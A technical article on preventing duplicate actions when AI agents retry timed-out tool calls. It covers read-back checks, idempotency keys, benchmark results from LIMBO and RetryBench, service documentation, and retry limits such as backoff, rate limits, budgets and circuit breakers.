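In the example, T is 30 seconds, λ is zero and δ is 90 seconds. An agent that waited until 120 seconds would have avoided this duplicate, but it would still have created one if the request had taken effect after 150 seconds.

The condition on δ is stricter than necessary. The agent can't tell the two cases apart until the late charge appears in the records, at δ + λ, so it can also create a duplicate by resending after the original has taken effect but before the records show it. Slower records lengthen the period in which this can happen.

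The proposition allows a rule that sometimes doesn't finish the task. If the delay has no limit, an agent that can only check therefore has to risk either paying twice or leaving the invoice unpaid.

Better records would not remove this choice, because even a perfect record of the current state can't show a charge that hasn't happened yet. Li gave one version of the harness access to the simulator's true current state, which no real service offers. It still produced duplicates in 46% of late-commit runs, compared with 61% when the same four models did their own checking.

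### How long does the agent have to wait?

An agent can make a retry safe by checking first if the service guarantees that a request takes effect within a certain time or not at all. The agent can wait for that time plus the lag in the records, then check. An empty result proves that the request never ran, so a retry is safe. The proof of Proposition 1 does not apply here because it needs a delay longer than the agent's wait.

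Li tested this with a harness that intercepted repeated requests. The harness held each repeat until a set time after the original request (plus any documented lag), then ran a read-back and let the repeat through only if the original's effect was missing. Li used both of LIMBO's late-commit delays, a fixed 90 seconds and one that varies between 40 seconds and two hours.

| Assumed limit on the delay | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Minutes per run | Exactly-once success, varying delay | Minutes per run |
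|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent decides) | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| 15 minutes | Not tested | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 |
| 1 hour | Not tested | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 |

With the fixed delay, the results depended almost entirely on whether the assumed limit exceeded 90 seconds. A two-minute limit nearly eliminated duplicates and added less than a minute to the average run, because only repeated requests had to wait.

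When the delay varied, longer waits brought diminishing gains. Li chose the delays so that each doubling in length was equally likely, making a delay of 30 to 60 minutes as common as one of 5 to 10. Raising the waiting limit from 5 to 15 minutes increased success by only four percentage points. Even the one-hour limit was too short for 18% of the delays, and every repeat sent in those cases created a duplicate.

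A harness given the exact time each request would take effect reached 99% in 19.5 minutes per run, the best that waiting could achieve with these delays. An agent given only the two-hour maximum delay could also have been safe, but only by waiting the full two hours each time, a wait that idempotency keys avoid.

So the useful information is a short upper limit on the delay, one that the service enforces. Knowing the typical delay isn't enough, because the duplicates come from unusually long ones. Li writes that few services document such a limit, and none of LIMBO's tools did. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a limit on the first request doesn't automatically cover later ones, so if the retry also times out, the agent needs a limit for that request too.

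### What would justify a retry?

In RetryBench's scoring, Liu and colleagues count a retry as justified only if the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no further effect, or if the evidence shows that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. An empty read-back alone meets neither condition.

The test uses four software tasks, such as opening an issue and publishing a release. After the model decides what to do about the timeout, a program plays out that decision in three hidden situations where the read-back could have returned "not_found". In the first, the request ended without doing anything. In the second, it is still running and will succeed. In the third, it has succeeded but the read-back is out of date. A retry without a valid key creates a duplicate in the second and third situations, while leaving the matter unresolved means the work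 is not done only in the first.

GPT-5.6 Terra usually retried when the prompt did not explain what "not_found" could mean. In another part of the study, the prompt explained that this response could be out of date and that the first request might still take effect. It also included the original idempotency key and described how the service would handle that key. With this prompt, Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose the safe retry in all 160 decisions. The explanation and the key were added together, so this comparison doesn't show which one made the difference.

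GPT-5.6 Luna was easier to mislead. It made the safe retry in all 40 decisions when the prompt showed only the right key. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna made the safe retry only 10 times and used the wrong key 11 times. Relabeling the invalid key as an "Alternative key string" raised the number of safe retries to 39. The 11 retries with the wrong key would have worked if the first request had failed, so a test that covered only that case would have counted them as successes.

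RetryBench and LIMBO both treat an empty read-back as weak evidence, and Liu and colleagues credit Li's proof. But each RetryBench test ends after one decision, so waiting never produces new information. That makes LIMBO the better evidence on whether waiting works. RetryBench does show more clearly whether a particular retry was justified or just lucky.

Zhu and colleagues went further and blocked unjustified retries. Their system lists every situation that fits the evidence so far and refuses any action that could add a duplicate in even one of them. They tested four decision methods with this safety check, from simple rules for checking and waiting to a planner that looked several steps ahead. Each method safely completed 28 of 37 simulated cases, handed six to a person and left three unresolved. The extra planning therefore gained very little, although the planner used about 9.5 seconds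 of computation in total, compared with about 0.13 seconds for the check-and-wait rules.

These results are consistent with Proposition 1 because the methods had information that LIMBO's agents lacked. Each received a model of the service with the possible outcomes and delays of every request. If a case included a request with an unknown delay, the system did not certify the task as complete while that request remained open.

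Small language models did much worse behind the same safety check. When Zhu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash the evidence and the available actions, the models completed 9 of 58 cases, and the system rejected 317 of their 399 proposals as unsafe. They completed 30 of 58 when the prompt also included the planner's recommended next step. The models were never given advice from the simple rules, which might have helped as much.

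### Agents that could not check made fewer duplicates

In LIMBO, the six stronger models duplicated actions less often on the platform that has no way to list posts than they did for non-idempotent actions they could check. On that platform, they duplicated actions in 13% of runs in which a faulty request had taken effect or later did. For the actions they could check, the rate was 28% with up-to-date records and 31% with lagging ones.

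The agents asked the simulated on-call operator in 87% of the runs on the platform that had no list to read. Where a list existed, they usually read it and trusted the result, even though the first request could still be in progress. Li concludes that a read-back that misses requests still in progress can be worse than none.

Services still have reason to keep their read-backs, because without them agents would have to ask a person after every lost acknowledgement, including the many that a quick check would settle. The 13% figure also comes from a single platform, and LIMBO's operator is unusually helpful, always telling the truth and answering late enough for a request delayed by 90 seconds to have taken effect.

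A real operator may be asleep, or may look at the same incomplete record as the agent. In a separate test where the operator never answered, Li found a duplicate rate of 26%, compared with 28% when the operator was available. Agents evidently didn't respond to silence by resending everything. But most of the actions in that test had a read-back, so the result is weak evidence about services where asking the operator is the only option.

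Zhu and colleagues count a task that the agent hands off to a person as unfinished. In LIMBO, a run can still count as a success if the agent asks an operator for help and then completes the task correctly, but the success rate doesn't account for the time the operator spends helping.

### A guard that made one model less careful

Li also built a guard, a layer in the harness that extends verify-before-retry. It attaches idempotency keys where the service accepts them and checks again once any documented lag has passed. It blocks a repeat that nobody can verify and tells the model to ask a person. It adds a note to ambiguous errors that the outcome is unknown and that the guard will check before any identical retry.

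Across four models, the guard reduced the duplicate rate from 9% to zero after a lost acknowledgement and from 21% to zero after a misleading 500 error. For late commits, however, the rate rose from 61% to 68%, mostly because GPT-6 Sol's rate rose from 50% to 71%.

Without the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 12% of its late-commit runs. With the guard, it asked in 3%, and the share of runs in which it checked and then retried rose from 59% to 88%. Li argues that the note reassured the model, which then gave up its own more cautious approach. The guard's read-back was no better at finding a request in progress, so the retries went through.

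The change in behaviour fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Li tested the guard without its note only on the two models that it helped most, and their duplicate rate stayed at 36%. Li didn't test whether GPT-6 Sol would have kept asking for help if the note had been worded differently. Li recommends attaching keys silently, or telling the model that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

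The guard still helped MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which often skipped the check without it. Its exactly-once success rose from 59% to 76% across all the faults tested, while GPT-6 Sol's fell from 79% to 76%. A team that installs such a guard should therefore test it with its own model and include requests that take effect late.

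## How do idempotency keys prevent duplicates, and when do they fail?

An idempotency key is an identifier that the client sends with every attempt at the same request, so that the service can recognise copies and carry out only one of them. The client can then retry without knowing what happened to the first attempt. Without a key, checking whether the first attempt succeeded doesn't make a retry safe, because that attempt may still be in progress and the service will treat the retry as a new request. The key prevents duplicates only if the client reuses it for every attempt and the service records it correctly.

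In *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* (ACM Queue, 2012), Helland argued that systems that resend messages need idempotence to be reliable. According to a draft internet standard by Jena, HTTP, the protocol behind web requests, defines GET, PUT and DELETE as idempotent, meaning they are harmless to repeat. It does not define POST that way, and most services use POST for charges and refunds. An idempotency key makes a POST request idempotent too.

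### One refund, two timeouts

Suppose a customer who paid $40 is owed $10 back. A service that allows partial refunds could easily pay this twice. The harness's side of the procedure looks like this:

```
refund(action_id, charge, amount):
    op = load(action_id)
    if op does not exist:
        op = {key: new random ID, charge, amount, time: now}
        save(action_id, op)              # before the first attempt
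    loop:
        if nearly 24 hours have passed since op.time: ask a person
        reply = send(op.charge, op.amount, op.key)
        if reply is a timeout or "still in progress": wait and try again
        otherwise: return reply
```

The `action_id` identifies this one refund and could be the number of the support ticket that approved it. The harness has to save the key before it sends the request. If it crashed after sending but before saving, it would restart without the key, make a new one and risk a second refund. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the same order for agents in general, with the intention and its identifier recorded before the action so that a replacement process can find the unfinished action and retry it under the same identifier.

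The service's side is a little longer:

```
handle(request, key):
    if claim(key, request) succeeds:     # only one copy can succeed
        in one transaction:
            reply = carry out request
            store reply under key
        return reply
    old = look up key
    if old.request differs from request: return "key reused" error
    if old has no reply yet: return "still in progress"
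    return old.reply
```

Checking whether the key exists and recording it must be a single atomic step. Otherwise, two copies of a request that arrive together could both find the key unused, and both would go ahead. A database can prevent this by refusing to store the same key twice.

Here is the refund when the first request gets stuck in the network and the acknowledgement of the second gets lost:

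| Time | What the harness does | What the service does | Refunded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Saves the key and sends the refund | Nothing, because the request has not arrived | $0 |
| 30 seconds | Times out and sends it again | Claims the key and refunds $10, but the reply gets lost | $10 |
| 60 seconds | Times out and sends it a third time | Finds the key and returns the stored reply | $10 |
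| 90 seconds | Has moved on | Receives the first request, finds the key and refunds nothing | $10 |

Without the key, the customer would have received $30. A read-back would miss the late arrival at 90 seconds, but the service handles it here without the agent's help.

### Changed requests, early repeats and expired keys

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a service that works much like this. Once Stripe begins to carry out a request, it saves the status code and body of its reply and returns them for any repeat with the same key. If it rejects a request before starting, for instance because a parameter is invalid, it doesn't save a reply, so the client can correct the problem and try again.

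Stripe also compares each repeat with the original request and returns an error if the parameters differ. According to Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015), it originally did this only when a client reused a key for a different kind of request. The stricter check affects agents more than ordinary programs, because a model may reword the refund's description when it retries. The agent may respond to the error by making a new key, and the reworded request then goes through as a second refund. The pseudocode avoids this by resending the saved request instead of the model's latest version.

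On EC2, Amazon's service for renting servers, some retries with changed parameters fail with a mismatch error, while others return success without doing anything further, according to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*. An agent that had changed the number of servers it wanted could take that success to mean the change had worked.

Stripe returns status code 409 if a repeated request arrives while the first is still running. The agent should then wait and resend the request with the same key, because a new key could start a second operation. It has to distinguish this 409 from other errors that look like failures. According to AWS, a duplicate-request error on a retry usually means the first attempt succeeded, so the program should treat that error as a success.

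Keys also expire, and services differ enormously in how long they keep them:

| Service | How long a key works |
|---|---|
| Chargebee | 30 minutes |
| Stripe, API v1 | At least 24 hours |
| Stripe, API v2 | 30 days |
| Amazon Pay | Indefinitely |

The extremes come from Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* and Amazon Pay's documentation. After a key expires, the service may treat a repeat as a new request. Stripe therefore tells developers using API v1 to stop retrying after 24 hours, whether with the old key or a new one, and to investigate instead. An agent that pauses overnight for a person's approval can reach that limit after only a few attempts. With a 30-minute window, even a slow request is a risk, because if a retry succeeds at once and the original arrives two hours later, the longest delay in Li's tests, the service may no longer have the key on record.

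Stripe's API v1 saves even code 500 errors and returns them when a request is repeated with the same key. Resending a refund request therefore won't issue a second refund, but it also won't show whether the first went through. Stripe sometimes completes a failed operation while recovering from an incident, without updating the stored reply. To find out, someone has to look up the refund itself or wait for a notification. API v2 reduces this problem by finishing partly failed work where possible and returning an updated reply.

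### When resending is guaranteed to work

Li proves in Proposition 2 that an agent can produce an effect exactly once, which checking cannot guarantee, by resending the request with the same idempotency key until it receives an acknowledgement. The proof assumes that the service executes the request for each key at most once and returns the original outcome to repeats. It also assumes that if a batch stops partway, repeating its key resumes the batch from that point.

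The proof is short:

1. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including one that is still in progress and one that the network has duplicated. At most one copy can therefore have an effect.
2. The agent keeps sending until the service acknowledges the request, so at least one copy has an effect.

This covers requests that never ran, lost acknowledgements, late commits, partly finished batches and redelivery. Unlike the rules that Proposition 1 excludes, it doesn't require a limit on how long a request can take.

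Real services only partly meet these assumptions. The first step of the proof fails if a key expires while a copy of the request is still in transit, or if the first attempt carried no key. The second step requires an acknowledgement to arrive eventually, but a client that keeps receiving a stored 500 error never gets one. Stripe's API v1 therefore provides the guarantee for an ordinary timeout within 24 hours, but not for every server error.

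### What happened when every service accepted keys

Where LIMBO's normal setup allowed idempotency keys, the stronger models attached one without being told to in 98% of the relevant runs, and the weaker models did so in 85%. When a request took effect despite a fault, even if only later, the stronger models duplicated 1.5% of the actions that accepted keys, compared with 28% of the non-idempotent actions that they could check in an up-to-date record.

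That comparison could partly reflect differences between the services. Li therefore changed the tool contract so that every non-idempotent action accepted a key, documented the new parameter in each tool's description, and changed nothing else. Four models ran the same tasks with the same faults. They attached keys in 98% of runs, and their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Duplicates with the normal contract | With keys on every action | With keys and Li's guard |
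|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading 500 error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Batch interrupted partway | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The last column adds the guard that had made GPT-6 Sol less careful under the normal contract. The guard's automatic keys are particularly useful for redelivery, where the request must carry a key from the start.

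Li then examined every late-commit run in which an agent resent a request under the new contract. In 432 retries, the agent reused the original key, and none created a duplicate. In another 56, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of these retries created duplicates. In the remaining two, the agent made a new key for the retry, in one case by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both created duplicates. About 12% of the retries were therefore unprotected, much more than one would expect from the 98% attachment rate. Some agents may have added a key only after the timeout, which is too late because the first request has already been sent without one.

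The guard's remaining 7% probably has a related cause. If the guard adds a key to the first attempt and the model supplies its own on the retry, the two requests carry different keys. Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and use it in place of any key the model sends on a retry, but did not test this.

When the delay varied, agents with keys reached 92% exactly-once success in under a minute per run, better than the harness that waited an hour. But when the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, they reached 91%, below the 99% of the harness that waited two minutes. A company with one service and a short, enforced time limit may therefore not need keys.

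Software on the agent's side also can't prevent every duplicate by itself. Even the harness that was given the time each request would take effect reached only 87% success across all the faults under the normal contract, and nearly all its duplicates came from redelivery to services without keys. Success reached 99% when every action had a key and the guard attached it. Even without the guard, keys on every action cut GPT-5.6 Sol's duplicate rate from 35–37% to zero in all four harnesses.

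These results are strong evidence that keys work when services honour them, but weaker evidence of how often agents will use them in practice. The tool descriptions explained the keys clearly, and every task specified that each action should happen exactly once, so agents may use keys less often elsewhere. Some real services also accept a key without acting on it. LIMBO's publishing tool takes a key for every social platform, but only Mastodon honours it. The agent knows this only from the tool's description, because a successful reply doesn't show whether the platform honoured the key.

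### Who should make the key?

Stripe's client libraries can generate idempotency keys automatically, and the Ruby library that Leach describes attaches one to its automatic retries. This key covers only the retries within one library call. If the call still fails after those retries and the model repeats the tool call, the library generates a new key, and the service treats the repeat as a separate refund. Stripe tells developers to create and save their own key when retries extend across library calls or restarts, as an agent's usually do because the model can retry too.

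The model could supply the key as part of the tool call, basing it on the intended action. In one LIMBO run, Claude Opus 5.5 announced a software release on Mastodon with the key `lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon`. The request timed out and the model sent it again without checking, which was safe because the service recognised the key. If the model has to regenerate a descriptive key, it has a fair chance of producing the same one. But it can also reorder the words or add `-retry1`, and any difference makes the service treat the retry as a new request.

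A harness can preserve an idempotency key more reliably than the model can, because it can store the exact string outside the conversation. This matters in long runs, where harnesses often replace earlier messages with a summary to fit the model's input limit, and the summary can easily omit a random 36-character identifier.

A crash is a greater danger. In AWS's runtime for long workflows, a restarted workflow replays its code from the beginning and reuses the saved results of the steps it finished. AWS warns that a key generated outside a saved step will change during the replay, so the service will treat the retry as a new request. The workflow should generate the key in its own step and pass the saved result to the step that sends the refund. The runtime's identifier for a step can also serve as the key, because it stays the same on every replay. If the model's output is also saved, the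 restarted workflow will carry out the original tool call instead of asking the model for a new one that might differ.

A timestamp makes a poor idempotency key. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* warns that clocks disagree and that two clients can use the same timestamp. A key based on the current time would also change with each retry. Stripe suggests a random identifier and advises against including personal information, such as an email address, in a key.

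### A retry or a second order?

A stored key helps only if the harness can identify which action the model is retrying. Featonby, an Amazon engineer, recommends that the caller attach an identifier that makes its intention explicit (article quoted in a reader's Hypothesis web annotation).

The harness may receive two identical tool calls with nothing to show whether the second is a retry or a new action. It could calculate the key from the contents of the call, so that identical calls always get the same key. That would stop an exact retry, but it would also block a genuine second order, and it would miss a retry in which the model had changed one word of an email. LIMBO's tool contracts reduce the problem of reworded retries by listing the fields that identify an action, such as the recipient and subject, so the harness could ignore the rest.

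The history of the run can also help distinguish a retry from a new request. Li's guard looks for an identical earlier call that ended in an ambiguous error and, if it finds one, assumes the new call is a retry. That assumption is sensible a few seconds after a timeout but less reliable an hour later, when the user may have asked for the same action again.

Where possible, the key should come from something that already distinguishes one order from another. Stripe suggests a shopping cart's identifier, which stays the same if the customer presses the button twice. It would also stay the same after a crash or a rewritten prompt, or if two agents processed the same cart. A genuine second order would have a new cart and therefore a new key. For the refund, the key can come from the approving ticket. If a task involves several emails, each one could get a number before the agent sends any of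 them.

A key derived from a cart can block valid retries. If the service stores an error under that key, later attempts get the same error even after the customer has fixed the cause. The harness then needs a second key for the same cart, but it should create one only after confirming that the first attempt failed and is no longer running. That confirmation requires the read-back that the key was supposed to make unnecessary.

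### When the service records the key too late

Proposition 2 also assumes that the service never carries out one key twice. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes a service that could break this rule. Oathpost is a governance layer that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and records every decision before it answers. Its client library sends the same key with each retry. But the service finishes with the key in a separate database transaction from the one that saves the decision:

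1. The service claims the key.
2. It saves the decision and commits the transaction.
3. In a second transaction, it marks the key as complete and stores the reply.

If an error occurs between the second and third steps, the service releases the key as though nothing had happened and then treats a retry as a new request. It evaluates the tool call again and gives the new decision a new identifier, so its separate check for duplicate records doesn't detect the repeat either.

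Releasing the key after an error means that a failed request can be retried, but an error does not prove that the request failed. If the database connection drops during a commit, the service cannot tell whether the commit succeeded, just as an agent cannot tell after a timeout whether its request succeeded.

Shaw found the fault by reading the code and did not observe a duplicate. No request had two decision records across 70 test runs with 155,946 requests, but the test program never resent a request, so those runs couldn't have exposed the fault. The triggering event did occur once, when the database saved a decision just before it crashed and the service, having received no confirmation, returned a temporary-unavailability error. The real client library retries after that error. From the code, Shaw concluded that a retry after the database recovered would have created a second record.

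In this system, a duplicate only adds an extra entry to an audit log. A payment service with the same design could refund a customer twice, even if the client made no mistakes.

The remedy is to complete the key in the same transaction as the action, so that the database saves both or neither. Shaw says this would take one more statement while the service holds a lock on the customer organisation's records. The service already holds the lock for about 13 milliseconds per decision, and a round trip to the database takes about 1.1 milliseconds, so the extra statement would probably lower the maximum rate by less than a tenth. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a similar approach that saves a receipt together with each change. Its prototype, which also checks that the information behind the agent's decision is still valid, added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit.

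A shared transaction works only when the action is a change to the service's own database. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* explains that keys become harder to implement once a request does more than change that database. A payment service that asks a bank to move money can't include the bank in its transaction. If the service crashes after the bank has acted, it may have no record of whether the money moved. AWS advises passing the key to every downstream service, and each of them has to honour it.

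### Why a protocol label isn't enough

MCP, the protocol that connects many agents to their tools, lets a server label a tool as idempotent. A harness could use the label to decide which failed calls to resend automatically. But a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes all such labels as hints. They aren't guaranteed to describe the tool correctly, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. A tool without the label is treated as non-idempotent, which is the safer default.

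The label also has only one value for the whole tool, so it can't show that a refund tool may be safe to repeat only if the call includes a key. Stripe's `stripe_api_write` tool both creates invoices and issues refunds, and a single yes or no can't describe every operation. The label also doesn't provide a key for the harness to send or specify how long the service will store one.

The protocol has changed since that post, and a newer version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification is dated July 28, 2026. Developers should check the definition in the version they use, but a label in any version can only describe what the server does. Li proposes that the protocol instead define a standard key parameter for non-idempotent tools, require a read-back for every action that changes something, and have servers document their delays. The key parameter would remove most of the duplicates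 seen in LIMBO, provided that the services behind the tools honoured the keys.

### When the service accepts no key

A company that controls the database can often prevent duplicates without keys. AWS suggests writing a row only if no row with the same identifier exists, or checking the current state and changing it within one transaction. LIMBO's ticket service similarly lets an agent close a ticket only if it is still open. A second attempt then changes nothing, whichever layer sent it.

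When someone else runs the service, durable execution (the crash recovery that runtimes such as AWS's and Temporal's provide) can at least limit the number of attempts. With AWS's at-most-once setting and retries turned off, a crash partway through a step makes the runtime raise a specific error instead of sending the request again. The error means the refund may or may not have gone through, so the workflow can check the records or ask a person.

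The alternative is to accept an occasional duplicate and reverse it with a compensating action, such as refunding a second charge, deleting a second post or cancelling a second deployment. Li lists several research systems that organise agents' work this way, including SagaLLM, Atomix and Cordon. Another, AgentRewind, can restore an agent's files and conversation to an earlier state but treats the agent's calls to outside services as irreversible.

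A refund may arrive after the customer has gone overdrawn, and LIMBO's email service cannot recall a message. A compensating request, such as a refund, can also time out, so it needs the same protection against duplicates as the original. Repeating a full refund is fairly safe because nothing is left to return, but repeating a partial refund can return too much money.

The agent must also notice the duplicate and reverse only one of the two charges. After a late commit, the second charge may not appear until the agent has finished its task and reported success. A system that relies on compensation therefore needs a later check that doesn't depend on the agent noticing the duplicate, such as a nightly comparison of charges with invoices.

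## Why do repeated attempts run away, and what do rate limits and budgets stop?

An idempotency key keeps a repeated refund from paying out twice, but it doesn't limit how often an agent tries, and every attempt can cost money. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes an accounting agent that made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells the case second-hand in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

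According to Churchill, a global financial services company had deployed the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, and the agent could directly read and change the company's billing databases. The agent reached a record with a corrupted null value (null normally marks an empty field), and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept attempting corrections, making more paid calls each time, instead of stopping or handing the record to a person. The loop, which began without any attack on the agent, also disrupted live transactions.

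These figures work out to an average of about $3.33 a call and at least four calls a second. An agent that waits for a large model's reply before each step rarely runs that fast, so this one was probably making calls in parallel, or starting calls that started others. Churchill describes the loop as recursive, which would fit, but doesn't say what the paid calls were.

Churchill also argues that adversarial testing would not have caught the problem, since there was no adversary. A simpler test might have caught it, such as giving the agent one corrupted record and a formatting tool that always fails, then counting its calls.

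### How three attempts become 81

Suppose each of the four layers that can resend a failed request makes up to three attempts, as LangChain's wrapper does by default. The client library sends the request three times before it reports a failure. The wrapper calls the library three times, which makes nine requests. The runtime runs that step three times, which makes 27, and if the model outputs the tool call three times, the service receives 81. The maximum is the product of the attempts that each layer allows, so developers who each chose a modest limit may together allow far more requests than any of them intended.

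Retry layers multiply the number of requests only when failures persist, because the first success ends the whole process. If each request fails with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of requests is 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹, where n is the maximum number of attempts. With three attempts per layer, n is 3 for one layer and 81 for four.

| Chance that a request fails | Average requests, one layer retrying | Average requests, four layers retrying |
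|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 |
| 100% | 3 | 81 |

A team that tests its agent against a service with occasional faults will therefore see almost no difference between the two designs. But in a full outage, the four-layer version can send 81 times the normal traffic, which may keep the service from recovering.

A corrupted record usually makes the same tool fail every time, so retry code should repeat only errors that may go away on their own, such as a refusal because the service is briefly unavailable. It also helps to allow retries in only one layer. For an agent, that layer should usually be the harness, which can keep the same idempotency key for every attempt. Hidden retries further down can also duplicate payments, as Li's tests showed.

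But fixed retry limits alone can't explain 15,000 calls. Even if each of the accounting agent's tool calls had produced 27 requests, the model would have had to output more than 550 tool calls. The agent must also have been in a loop that nothing stopped.

### Loops that nothing is certain to end

Hou and colleagues searched 6,549 public agent projects for loops that keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit. Their tool, IAL-SCAN, examines a project's Python code without running it:

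1. It records the loops, the model and tool calls, the data that grows with each pass (such as the message history), and any limits or exits.
2. It adds connections that exist only inside an agent framework. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can declare that one step leads to a second and the second leads back to the first, which creates a loop without any loop in the Python code.
3. It combines all this into a graph and looks for cycles.
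4. For each cycle that reaches a costly call or growing data, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
5. A language model discards candidates that look safe, and researchers review the rest.

An exit condition that depends on the model's output is not a limit. For instance, many agent loops end when the model stops requesting tools, but nothing guarantees that it will.

The code analysis produced 340 candidates, which the language model cut to 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of these as real failures, in 47 projects. The other six were also real loops, but each had a limit that the tool missed, such as a framework's default of three iterations. Unbounded retries were the largest group, with 17 failures. Another 16 were tool-call loops, and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns.

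One of the unbounded retries is in a project called LiteRAG, which asks a model to write a plan. In simplified form, the code works like this:

```
success = False
while not success:
    while not success:
        try:
            plan = parse(ask_model())
            success = True
        except ParseError:
            pass                  # ignore the error and ask again
    if plan is rejected:
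        success = False           # go back to the start
```

The inner loop requests a plan from the model until the program can parse the reply, and the outer loop starts again if a later check rejects the plan. A model that keeps making the same formatting mistake therefore keeps costing money. A cap on attempts would fix this, but it has to count across both loops, because a cap on the inner loop alone would reset each time the check rejected a plan.

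An NVIDIA project for building virtual assistants has a related fault. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. Each failure makes the next prompt longer, so the next call costs more. Hou and colleagues found this kind of growth in 19 of the 68 failures.

The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those searched, but the true share is probably higher. To look for missed cases, Hou and colleagues ran Codex and a plain language model on 264 of the projects. The two flagged 239 places that IAL-SCAN had not reported, and seven were real failures, including handwritten tool-call loops and conversations between agents. This check covered only projects in which IAL-SCAN had already found a candidate, not the other 6,285. Codex also missed 18 of the 68 failures that IAL-SCAN had found, and the plain model missed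 45.

The study shows that these loops could run indefinitely, but it doesn't measure how often they do. IAL-SCAN also can't identify an agent that stays within its limits but makes no progress, because progress depends on what the model outputs at run time.

### Waiting longer after each failure

With exponential backoff, a client doubles its wait after each failure, up to a maximum. It might wait one second, then two, then four, and eventually a minute each time. This gives an overloaded service time to recover and sharply reduces the number of attempts in a long outage.

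Plain backoff has a weakness when many clients fail together. If a service drops requests from 1,000 agents at the same moment, all 1,000 return after one second, again two seconds later and again four seconds after that. Each wave may overload the service again. Engineers therefore add jitter, a random variation in the wait. In one common version, full jitter, the wait before retry number n is:

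wait = a random time between 0 and min(M, B × 2ⁿ⁻¹)

B is the longest possible first wait, and M is the longest possible wait overall. If B is one second and M is one minute, a client that never succeeds makes about 125 attempts in an hour, at unpredictable intervals.

A reply with status code 429 (too many requests) or 503 (temporarily unavailable) may include a Retry-After field, which specifies the wait as a number of seconds or a time. The client should wait at least that long, plus some jitter, because many other clients may have received the same time. The harness should do the waiting, because a model that receives the refusal directly may have no way to wait and could repeat the call or call a different service.

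Backoff works only if code detects that a call has failed and that the next call is a repeat. The accounting agent's calls may have met neither condition. If the model returned a proposed correction that didn't work, the model call itself had still succeeded, so the client library would not have delayed the next one. If each correction was slightly different, a tool wrapper would have treated each as a new call and restarted its waits at one second.

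### A limit on calls of every kind

A rate limit counts successful calls as well as failures. Services and harnesses often implement it with a token bucket. The tokens are permits to make calls, not the pieces of text that language models process. The bucket gains r tokens a second until it holds b. Each call removes one token, and if the bucket is empty, the call has to wait or fail.

The agent can therefore make at most b + rt calls in any period of t seconds, because the bucket holds at most b tokens at the start and gains at most rt more by the end. For example, a bucket that holds up to 20 tokens and gains one every two seconds allows at most 50 calls in any minute.

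The capacity b allows a short burst of calls, such as reading 20 files at the start of a task, while r limits the long-run rate. If the limit is defined only as 30 calls a minute, with a count that resets every minute, an agent can make 60 calls in quick succession, 30 just before the reset and 30 just after it.

### Limits that end the attempts

A retry budget caps the total number of retries across all layers. If the four layers share a budget of three retries for one action, the service receives at most four requests instead of 81. A budget can also limit retries to a proportion of ordinary traffic. With a 10% limit, agents that normally send 1,000 requests a minute could add only 100 retries a minute, even if every request failed.

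Sharing the budget is the difficult part because different companies wrote the layers. A payment company's client library can't read a counter in another company's harness, so a developer may have to set the library's own retries to zero and let the harness count everything. The harness must also decide whether a new tool call from the model is a retry. If the model rewords the call, the harness can fail to count it as a retry, just as the reworded call can get a new idempotency key.

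Turn limits avoid that problem by counting every pass through the agent's loop, whatever its purpose. Hou and colleagues list such limits in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's kit for building agents, which raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. Developers can still disable a limit, set it far too high or attach it to the wrong loop. For example, an agent may work inside a larger loop, where a second model evaluates each answer and sends poor ones back. A cap on the inner agent's turns does not limit how many times the evaluator can restart it.

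Turn limits can also multiply, as retries do. If an agent may take 20 turns and can start another agent with the same limit on each turn, the second level can take 400 turns in total and a third level 8,000. A system that lets agents start others therefore needs one turn count for the whole run. Even with a shared count, a single turn may include several tool calls, and each call may send several requests.

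A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. It has three states:

1. While closed, it lets calls through and counts failures.
2. After a set number of failures, say five in a row, it opens and immediately refuses every call.
3. After a pause, it lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes, and if not, it opens again for another pause.

Like an explicit refusal from an egress filter, a refusal from an open breaker leaves no doubt about whether the request took effect.

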